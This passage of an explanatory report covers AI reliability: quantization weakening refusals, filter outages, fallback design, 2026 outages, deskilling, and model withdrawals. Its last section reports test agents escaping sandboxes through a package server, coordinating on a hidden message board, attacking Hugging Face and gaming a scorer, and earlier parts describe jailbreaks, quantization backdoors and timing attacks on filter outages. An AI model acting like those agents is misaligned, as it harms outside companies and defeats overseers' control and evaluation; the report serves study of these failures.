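The program replaces each weight w with the nearest allowed value,

w′ = a + s · round((w − a) / s).

If a group's weights range from −0.30 to 0.45, the step is 0.05. A weight of 0.16 is 9.2 steps above the bottom, so the program rounds to 9 steps and stores 0.15, an error of 0.01. If the largest weight in the group were 1.20 instead, the step would be 0.10, the same weight would be 4.6 steps up, and the program would store 0.20. One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for the other 63. The program also has to store a and s for each group, which adds half a bit per weight if they take 16 bits each.

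Each rounding error is small, but there are billions of them, and a developer can't tell from their size how they will affect refusals. Many users check only whether the compressed model still writes well. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether that check is enough, using six models of up to about 7 billion weights in 51 combinations of model and compressed format. In nine combinations, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while quality scores held steady or improved, and a tenth combination came close to the same pattern. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

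Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals in two situations. In the first, the model was given the opening words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and could continue or stop. In the second, the model received a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around its refusals, and wrote its own opening.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the original Beam language model with 8-bit (FP8) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions on the developer's own safety tests, and reports almost no change. The rates combine every kind of harm, so a fall in one area could cancel out a rise in another.

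| Source | Model | Compression | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit GPTQ | Refused harmful requests 68 points less often |
| Kadadekar | Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit AWQ | Refused harmful requests 23 points less often |
| Kadadekar | Up to six models | 5, 6 and 8 bits (GGUF formats) | Judged refusals changed by less than 3 points |
| Kaya | Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit, simple rounding | Complied with 34.8% of jailbreaks, down from 45.0% |
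| Kaya | Qwen2.5 3B | 4-bit, simple rounding | Continued a harmful answer in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0% |
| Kaya | Qwen3 4B | 4-bit, simple rounding | No significant change |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Beam | 8-bit and 4-bit | Refused 89.7% and 88.5% of harmful requests, against 88.9% for the original |

After compression, Llama 3.2 3B refused less often in one study and more often in the other. The studies used different prompts and compression methods, so both results may be right. The copy that refused more often also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it was not better at recognizing danger.

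Earlier results were just as mixed. Kaya describes a 2025 audit of 66 compressed models, by Kharinaev and colleagues, in which no compression method was consistently the safest. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness, but also a 2025 study by Lee that found considerable vulnerabilities at 4 bits.

Kaya's main experiment offers an explanation for the disagreement. The effect of rounding to 4 bits depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which changes with the model and the method. When Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights, or replaced them with random errors of the same size, refusals moved by a few points in either direction but by almost nothing on average. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the estimated effect. Adding half of each error roughly halved it, with Llama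 complying 5.8 points less often instead of 10.3. Another 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, left refusals unchanged in both affected models.

This is good evidence for three small models, but larger ones may behave differently. The size of the effects is also uncertain. The rise in Qwen's harmful continuations was about 6 points according to an AI judge, but it was 19 by Kaya's labels (range 6 to 33). Much of the difference came from answers that the test cut off just as the model began to comply.

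A single answer is a poor guide to how compression changes a model's behavior. Even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not change significantly, got a different verdict from the original on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. If a compressed model answers one harmful request that the original refuses, there may be another that it refuses and the original answers. A useful comparison requires running the same hundreds of prompts on both models.

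Kadadekar built a quicker screen that detects changes in how a model words its refusals, such as a less regular opening phrase. It flagged all ten dangerous combinations and put 23 of the 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group. But the screen was tuned on the same models and needs recalibration before use elsewhere.

An attacker can also design a model to misbehave only after compression. Both Kaya and Kadadekar cite work by Egashira and colleagues in which a model was harmless at full precision and harmful once quantized. Even thorough safety tests on the original will miss this because the compressed model has different weights. Someone who downloads a well-tested model and compresses it at home may be the first to run the harmful version. The remedy for both accidental and deliberate failures is to test the compressed file itself.

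### Filters that break

A filter that breaks can fail open, which leaves the model as capable as before with one check fewer, or fail closed, which blocks every request. (Developers sometimes also switch filters off on purpose for tests.)

Suppose users send a million harmful requests a year and a filter stops 99 percent of them. If the filter is always running, 10,000 get through each year. Anthropic reports that a classifier for Fable blocks one way around its safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, so the 99 percent figure is realistic for a narrow target, though perhaps not for harmful requests in general.

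Suppose the filter fails open and is down 0.1 percent of the time, or just under nine hours a year. If harmful requests arrive at random, 1,000 of the million arrive during outages. Ten of these would have got through anyway, so the outages admit 990 more, an increase of about 10 percent. Outages increase the share of all harmful requests that get through by the fraction of time the filter is down multiplied by the fraction it normally stops, here 0.001 × 0.99.

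The sum changes completely if attackers can wait for an outage or cause one, for example by overloading the filter.

| Harmful requests sent deliberately during an outage | Harmful requests admitted, out of a million |
|---|---|
| None, and the filter never fails | 10,000 |
| None, but the filter fails at random | 10,990 |
| 1 percent | 20,880 |
| 10 percent | 109,891 |
| All | 1,000,000 |

If attackers time one in a hundred harmful requests to arrive while the filter is down, roughly twice as many get through. An average uptime of 99.9 percent is therefore little assurance against people who are trying to get past the filter.

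Outages also matter more as filters improve. Two independent filters that each stop 99 percent of harmful requests would let through 100 of every million. If both run on the same server and fail open together 0.1 percent of the time, random outages alone raise that to about 1,100. If they run on separate servers that fail independently at the same rate, the total would be about 120.

Failing closed avoids all of this, but at the same 0.1 percent, a service with 100 million harmless requests a year would turn away 100,000 of them. Failing closed also lets an attacker who can crash the filter shut down the service for everybody.

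Whether a filter should fail open or closed depends on how much harm a single admitted request could do. A furniture shop's chatbot that might occasionally let a rude message through should probably fail open. The risk is greater with Fable, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 without these classifiers, and only to selected partners. If Fable's classifiers failed open, the public would have access to something close to Mythos 5, with only the model's trained refusals and later checks to limit misuse.

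An operator can sometimes avoid the choice by sending all requests to a weaker model that is acceptable without the filter, provided that model has enough capacity. Anthropic's API fails closed at a similar point. When a classifier blocks a request and the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal to the developer and does not send the request back to Fable.

### Switching back and forth

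Switching between two controllers may be unsafe even if each is safe on its own. A system near the limit of what its main controller can handle may switch to the backup, recover slightly, switch back and repeat this every few seconds. The racing vehicle with a degradation mode could do this if the confidence level of its position estimate hovered around a threshold.

Consider a delivery robot that should follow a line on the floor. Let x be its distance from the line in centimeters and y the error in its heading in degrees. Once a second, the active controller makes a correction:

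- Main controller: the new x is 2y, and the new y is 0.
- Backup controller: the new x is 0, and the new y is 2x.

Either controller alone removes any error within two seconds. Now start the robot 1 centimeter off the line and alternate between the controllers.

| Time (seconds) | Backup only (x, y) | Alternating, backup first (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
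| 2 | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 8) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (16, 0) |

The backup controller turns a small sideways error into a larger heading error, which it would correct a second later. But the main controller takes over first and turns the heading error into an even larger sideways error. The error doubles every second, and the robot soon hits a wall, even though each controller is stable on its own and no part is broken.

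The cure is to let each controller finish its work. Suppose that either controller alone keeps the error after t seconds below

c · e^(−λt)

times the error at the start. Here λ is the rate at which errors die away, and c, which is at least 1, allows for temporary growth at the beginning. If the system switches every T seconds, the error at one switch is at most c · e^(−λT) times the error at the previous one. It is certain to shrink if that factor is below 1, which means

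T > ln(c) / λ.

With c = 3 and λ = 0.5 per second, the minimum time between switches is ln(3)/0.5, or about 2.2 seconds. If the system switches every 4 seconds, the error shrinks to at most 41 percent of its size between one switch and the next, and to at most about 1 percent after five such intervals. Switching more often than every 2.2 seconds may still be stable, but this argument doesn't prove it. If the controllers differ, the engineer has to use the larger c and the smaller λ, and measure the error in the same way for both.

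A minimum time between switches is a problem in an emergency, because a robot about to hit someone can't wait 2.2 seconds for its backup controller. The engineer can allow an immediate switch to the backup and delay only the return. In the worst case, the main controller then runs for almost no time and multiplies the error by c, so the backup has to offset the error growth from both switches. It must stay in control for more than 2 ln(c)/λ, which is 4.4 seconds in this example.

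The formula needs an error that the engineer can measure and a guaranteed rate at which that error shrinks. A conversation has neither, so the formula can't give a minimum time between switches from one language model to another. Keeping a conversation on the fallback for a while still seems sensible, because models copy each other's habits. Anthropic's API does this, but mainly to avoid paying for attempts that the classifiers would block again.

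### Whether to have a fallback at all

Engineers at Amazon have argued that large online services should mostly avoid fallbacks that run only in emergencies. Such a fallback is hard to test because the team has to reproduce the failure that triggers it. A bug in it can go unnoticed for years, as happened with the old trading function at Knight Capital. The fallback also starts only after something has failed, and it receives all the traffic at once.

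Suppose a company's main model answers 950 requests a second and its fallback answers 50 but can handle 200. If the main model fails, all 1,000 requests a second go to the fallback. It becomes overloaded and fails, so the users it was already serving lose their service too. The Amazon engineers prefer to put the effort into making the normal system more reliable instead, or to run the fallback all the time so that everyday traffic tests it.

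Control engineers have a strong case for switching to a simpler backup. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and others developed for control systems, a complex main controller runs the machine and a simple backup is ready to take over. Engineers prove in advance which states the backup can safely recover the machine from. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine leaves those states, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the main controller.

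A warehouse cart that moves at 2 meters per second and brakes at 1 meter per second squared needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 meters to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to react, the cart covers another 0.4 meters, so the monitor has to act at least 2.4 meters from any obstacle. This distance is the same whether the main controller is a simple program or a neural network that no one fully understands.

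The proof applies only when its assumptions hold. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the cart needs 4.4 meters to stop. Bloomfield and colleagues include a template for arguing that this kind of monitor is adequate, with separate guards for the system's environment, health and behavior. For the cart, the environment guard would have to detect the wet floor.

The two positions are largely compatible because they apply to different kinds of fallback. Amazon's argument applies to a fallback that is about as complex as the normal system, shares its servers or data, and must carry the full load despite rarely being run. The Simplex argument applies when engineers can define safety precisely and the backup is simple enough to verify and can take over in time. A verified brake controller can stand idle for a year, but the brakes themselves still need testing.

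A fallback language model is too complex for such a proof, so Amazon's advice suits it better. Using Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable fits that advice reasonably well, because Opus 4.8 receives blocked requests every day and has its own users. A company that keeps a small model on spare servers in case its main supplier fails has neither a proof nor daily use to rely on, but it could at least send that model a few percent of its normal traffic.

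For a language model, the backup that engineers can verify is much simpler, such as a program that blocks all tool calls and shows a fixed message. This may be the best backup available for an agent that buys plywood, but it works less well for a robot in motion or a person who urgently needs an answer.

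## People and services left without the system

When no program can take over from an AI system, people have to do the work. A driver may have seconds to react, while a company that loses its language model may have hours to find another. Staff who have relied on AI for months may have become worse at doing the job without it.

### Taking over within seconds

Many partly automated cars steer and brake by themselves, but the driver has to take over when they can't continue. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and others combined 129 experiments on such handovers. Takeover times averaged about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone, when the warning was only visual and when they hadn't practiced a takeover earlier in the experiment.

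Drivers took longer to resume control from an automated system when the situation was less urgent, so experiments that stage emergencies produce short times. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over at 70 mph with no emergency. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds when they had nothing else to do and about 6 when they were reading. The slowest driver would have covered about 800 meters at 70 mph before taking over.

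Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they are fully in control of the car. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers given five seconds' warning reacted sooner but drove worse than those given seven.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a car to give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it starts to stop by itself. That would have been enough time for most drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study to take the wheel, but not for the slowest. Drivers in Merat's study needed much longer to steer steadily.

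Having more time to respond doesn't help people who don't understand what has changed. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. A pilot took the controls within seconds but pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the crew never recognized the stall. The aircraft hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

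### Why a repaired service can stay down

A company that loses an online AI service usually has more time to respond than a pilot does, but its software may prolong the outage because most programs that call such a service retry failed requests.

Suppose a service can answer 1,500 requests a second and normally receives 1,000. Its customers' programs wait ten seconds for each answer and retry up to three times. If a fault then stops the service for several minutes, each request leads to four attempts, and the load rises to 4,000 a second.

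When engineers fix the fault, the service can again answer 1,500 requests a second, but 4,000 are arriving. The queue grows by 2,500 a second and after six seconds holds 15,000 requests, which is ten seconds of work. Every request that arrives after that expires before the server reaches it. The server then spends all its time answering expired requests, and the customers' programs keep retrying because every attempt fails, so the service stays down.

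The service could recover if it rejected excess requests immediately instead of queuing them. It would then answer 1,500 live requests a second while only 1,000 new ones arrived, so the excess would soon disappear.

Customers can also limit their retries. Google's engineers describe capping them at 10 percent of requests, which would keep the load in this example at 1,100 a second, well within capacity. Waiting longer between attempts helps in a short outage, but in a long one each request still produces four attempts. Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. If a shop's agent, its harness and a gateway each make up to four attempts, one request can become 64 attempts (4 × 4 × 4).

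Amazon Web Services had a similar problem in October 2025. According to the company, engineers repaired the original database addressing fault by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. But a system that manages Amazon's physical servers then had to renew its connections to a very large number of them, and the renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart parts of the system, and customers could not start new virtual machines normally until 1:50 p.m.

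An outage can also spread from one company to another. When one service fails, its users may switch to a competitor and overload it, just as they can overload an emergency fallback. Programs run by the competitor's own customers then start retrying their failed requests too.

### The outages of September 3, 2026

Several of the largest AI services had problems on the same morning in September 2026. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. The table combines times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), all converted to Pacific time.

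| Service | Start | End | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An unspecified infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:45 a.m., from user reports | Two to three and a half hours later | An outage at a computing center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | First fix at 8:17, fully resolved at 9:55 | A routing error, then a second period of errors |
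| Gemini | About 7:45 a.m., from user reports | About 8:15 a.m. | None |

The times are approximate. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says the ChatGPT outage started 15 minutes later. It also reports that Google never confirmed a full Gemini outage and acknowledged only a fault affecting newly created API keys, the codes that let a developer's software use a model. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) reported during the outages that Google's status page listed no problem with Gemini, although hundreds of users had reported one.

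Nobody has established a common cause for the outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether they were a coincidence or came from a shared dependency. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologized to "impacted compute partners" after the Memphis outage, so the fault also affected other companies. Xinhua found no public confirmation that these included Anthropic or OpenAI.

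Another possible explanation is that users switching from Claude caused the problems at ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's, and developers switching to Gemini would have needed new API keys, the only thing Google said was faulty. But this is a guess, and the routing error OpenAI reported could explain ChatGPT's trouble without any diverted users.

Most of the documented effects were inconveniences. Users filed more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT on an outage-tracking site, but that total does not show what losses they suffered. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, also had trouble, which it blamed on the faults at Grok and Claude.

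Buying from two suppliers protects a company only if the suppliers fail independently. If each is down 0.5 percent of the time, or about 44 hours a year, their independent failures would overlap for about 13 minutes a year. If both also rely on a data center that fails for four hours a year, they will be down together for at least four hours.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners, on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government placed both under export controls with immediate effect. Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models, but it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

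The rule also applied to users inside the United States because US law treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe notes that, in the extreme case, global companies might have to base staff access to tools on citizenship instead of role.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 26, the government approved the return of Mythos to some US organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1.

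Officials and security leaders disagree about whether the danger justified the suspension. Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. Amazon had taken its concerns to the White House, and Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration. But a group of security leaders argued in an open letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

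That letter describes a plausible harm, since Mythos's partners used it to find weaknesses before attackers did. But neither Anthropic nor Steptoe identifies an attack that succeeded because the models were unavailable. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organizations could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years could have done much more damage.

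Customers also needed different substitutes for the two losses. In June, a customer could have switched to an older Claude model, because the order covered only the two new ones. In September, switching to an older model might have failed, because the errors affected Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as well as newer models. Even when a substitute is available, it may not be good or safe enough.

### Doctors who go back to working without AI

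The most widely cited evidence that AI weakens professional skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how doctors who use such a tool perform when it is off.

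Four centers in Poland introduced the tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

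However, more than the AI changed between the two periods. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been under more pressure, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

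The results on days with AI also make the cause uncertain. With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent from before they had it. The AI may have only partly made up for a loss of skill, but a change in the mix of patients could also have lowered the rate both with and without the AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

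Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raises several of these concerns and adds that detection rates were low overall, so the result may not apply to US doctors, whose target rate is 35 percent. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool does one part of the job reliably, doctors may simply shift their attention to other parts. They think this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs to work without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question.

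In a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
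| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group in the Norwegian study did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (range 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (range 0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian doctors are therefore unlikely to have had a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but they may have had a smaller one.

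The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. Practice may also have hidden a loss. The less experienced doctors' final phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they would probably have improved in that time anyway. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which found no decline in unaided detection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study a reassuring signal.

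In October 2026, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* reported direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. A hospital therefore can't assume that its doctors will or won't do worse in an AI outage. It would have to measure their results with and without AI.

### Students who lose access

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a randomized experiment at a Turkish high school. Some students could use ordinary GPT-4 while they practiced math, others used a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a control group had no AI. All the students then took a test without AI.

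The results appear in KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* and in a survey of such experiments, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which puts the number of students at 839. Students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48 percent more practice problems than the control group but scored 17 percent lower on the test. That is a drop of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. Students with the hint version solved 127 percent more practice problems than the control group and did about as well on the test.

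The students with ordinary GPT-4 were still learning the material, and they apparently learned less of it while the AI was helping. The colonoscopy studies examine whether doctors have lost skills they already had. A company needs to watch for both problems, because staff who started after the AI arrived may never have learned to do the job without it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found similar effects over much shorter periods. In one of its experiments, 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, half of them with AI help at first. On the final three questions, which everyone answered without help, the people who had used AI solved 76 percent and the others 89 percent. The AI users also skipped more questions. These effects appeared within a single session, so lower motivation is a more likely cause than forgotten skills.

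*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Participants finished a work task and then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI for the task did no worse than the others, and some did slightly better. The reading experiment, however, gave people new problems. AI may well help people understand one problem and still leave them less willing or able to tackle the next one alone.

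*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) tracked a commercial math platform for almost three years after ChatGPT's release and found that students spent less time on problems and learned less. The study was observational, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

### People who miss a particular model

Some users mourn a chatbot when a company changes or withdraws it. In February 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed erotic role-play, then restored it the next month for people who had joined before February. De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School analyzed forum posts from before and after the removal. Many users felt that their companion had become somebody else, and these users were more likely to mourn it. In further surveys, users of companion chatbots reported feeling closer to the chatbot than to their best human friend.

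OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days. Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the protest that followed. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others were attached to it as a companion. Much of their anger was about losing the choice between models.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, so the notice was evidently not enough to prevent distress. Nobody knows whether the notice reduced distress, because the people still using the model in February were probably the most attached to it.

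The grief in these posts seems real, but people who post about a loss are not typical users, and nobody can tell from a post whether someone's health suffered. Keeping GPT-4o also had risks. Its flattery had worried OpenAI in 2025, and keeping the model, like removing it, might harm someone deeply attached to it.

### When to give notice

Advance notice of a shutdown lets customers test a substitute, finish work in progress and brief the staff who will take over. But a dangerous system can do more harm during the notice period. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its faulty router kept trading.

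In principle, another day of notice before a shutdown is worth giving if the disruption it prevents outweighs the harm the system is likely to do that day. Suppose an immediate shutdown would cost a model's customers €5 million, each day of notice halves the remaining cost, and the model does €1 million of harm each day it runs. Two days of notice would then be best, because the first day saves customers €2.5 million and the second €1.25 million, but a third would save only €625,000.

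| Days of notice | Disruption (€ million) | Harm while running (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 | **3.25** |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3 | 3.63 |

Two days' notice is best here. If the model did €3 million of harm a day, the first day of notice would cost more than it saved, and the developer should shut the model down immediately. In practice, both numbers are guesses, and the harm may take the form of a small chance of a very large loss. Attackers can also learn from the notice how long they have left to exploit a flaw.

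A developer can often avoid the choice by limiting the withdrawal. It can block the dangerous function immediately and retire the rest of the model over several weeks, or cut off new users first. These measures take preparation. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in June, so an order about some of them led to a suspension for all of them.

Removing a model overnight, as OpenAI did in August 2025, is hard to justify when nothing urgent is wrong with it. Running the old and new versions together for longer costs money, but it gives customers time to find out what they depended on.

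### Proposals for mandatory fallback plans

Advance notice does not help in an unplanned outage, so some proposals would require organizations to have a substitute ready. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical functions. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems may use backup plans to make those systems robust, but they are not required to. After the power cut in San Francisco, the city asked for mandatory emergency plans for robotaxis.

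One proposal would require AI providers to be able to move customers quickly to a weaker, more trusted model if they discover a serious danger in the current one, much as the law in many places requires hospitals to have backup power. This could make regulators and developers more willing to shut a dangerous model down, because the shutdown would cause less damage. The proposal would have suited the Fable suspension, but it may not help when a fault disables all of a provider's models at once.

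Another proposal would have high-hazard sites, such as chemical plants, prove that they can run safely for 72 hours without AI. The operator would specify in advance which signs of trouble require switching off the AI, and would let the person at the controls do so without waiting for approval. The operator would also set a target time, such as 30 minutes, for staff to stabilize the plant under manual control. When the AI was switched back on, it would only give advice at first, before it was allowed to control anything.

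The main objections to mandatory plans are cost and paperwork. Keeping people trained for work they rarely do is expensive, and a small furniture maker whose agent is down can order plywood by phone. An organization can also write a plan that nobody has tried, which may be worse than having none if managers rely on it. Mandatory plans therefore make the most sense where an outage could injure people or stop an essential service, and only if the organization has to rehearse them.

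A fallback plan should specify which losses of service it covers. A hospital that uses AI to sort its scans might switch to an older model if its supplier withdraws the current one, and to a second supplier if the first goes down. If both go down, the hospital needs enough radiologists to read the urgent scans without AI and a way to decide which scans can wait.

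## Test runs and internal use without the normal safeguards

Developers usually run a new model on their own machines before the public can use it, often with fewer protections than it will have after release. In 2026, several organizations found that models in such runs had attacked real companies and people.

### Why developers test a model without its filters

To find out how much damage a model could do, a developer has to test it without the safeguards it will later have. If a model can break into 60 of 100 practice computers but a filter blocks 95 percent of its attempts, it will break into only about three with the filter on and look weak. An attacker who gets around the filter has a model that can break into 60, so the developer needs that number to decide how strong the filter must be.

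A developer can switch off the filters around a model, and can also test a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. In the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents described below, the filters were off but the models still had their safety training.

With the filters off, safety depends mainly on the *sandbox*, a computing environment closed off from other systems. If the sandbox has a gap, little besides the model's own judgment prevents harm. The table compares OpenAI's protections in mid-2026. Its internal-use column describes the first deployment of a model built for long tasks.

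| Protection | Public service | Internal use | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Filters against cyberattacks | On | Not reported | Off |
| Instructions to stay within bounds | Detailed system prompt | The user's instructions | Short general prompt and the rules of the task |
| Review of actions | A second model can check risky actions | Blocks and approvals for single actions | None |
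| Monitoring | Automated checks for misuse | Mainly of coding agents | General security alerts |
| Isolation | Depends on the customer's setup | Sandbox | Sandbox without direct internet access |

A test justifies removing only some of these protections. Filters and refusals lower the model's score, so the developer has to remove them. But a monitor that stops a run when the agent attacks something outside the test can stay on, because it hardly affects the score.

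### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

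The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent has to turn a particular weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI was measuring two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The other was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both ran without the filters, the production system prompt or the second model that reviews risky actions.

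The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server. The server was meant only to supply packages, but agents could also use it to leave messages for agents in other sandboxes, and previously unknown flaws let them reach the internet through it.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team notices agents in training exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
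| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the message board, and the on-call team lets the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package server, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach |
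| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare stolen credentials and find that they match |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes the missed warnings. OpenAI concedes that its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July.

The restart on July 7 was itself hazardous. OpenAI had closed the route that the agents used in June, but they got through the rebuilt server less than two days after it came online. The research model had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available. OpenAI's later review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and rebuilding the server could not remove that habit.

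OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent joined in. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

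Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for ready-made solutions.

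OpenAI made the connection nine days after the breach began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The July 19 alert came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and without that attack the discovery might have taken longer. The same day, agents running on a third model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. The test runs were supposed to be separate, but state left on the shared server persisted between them.

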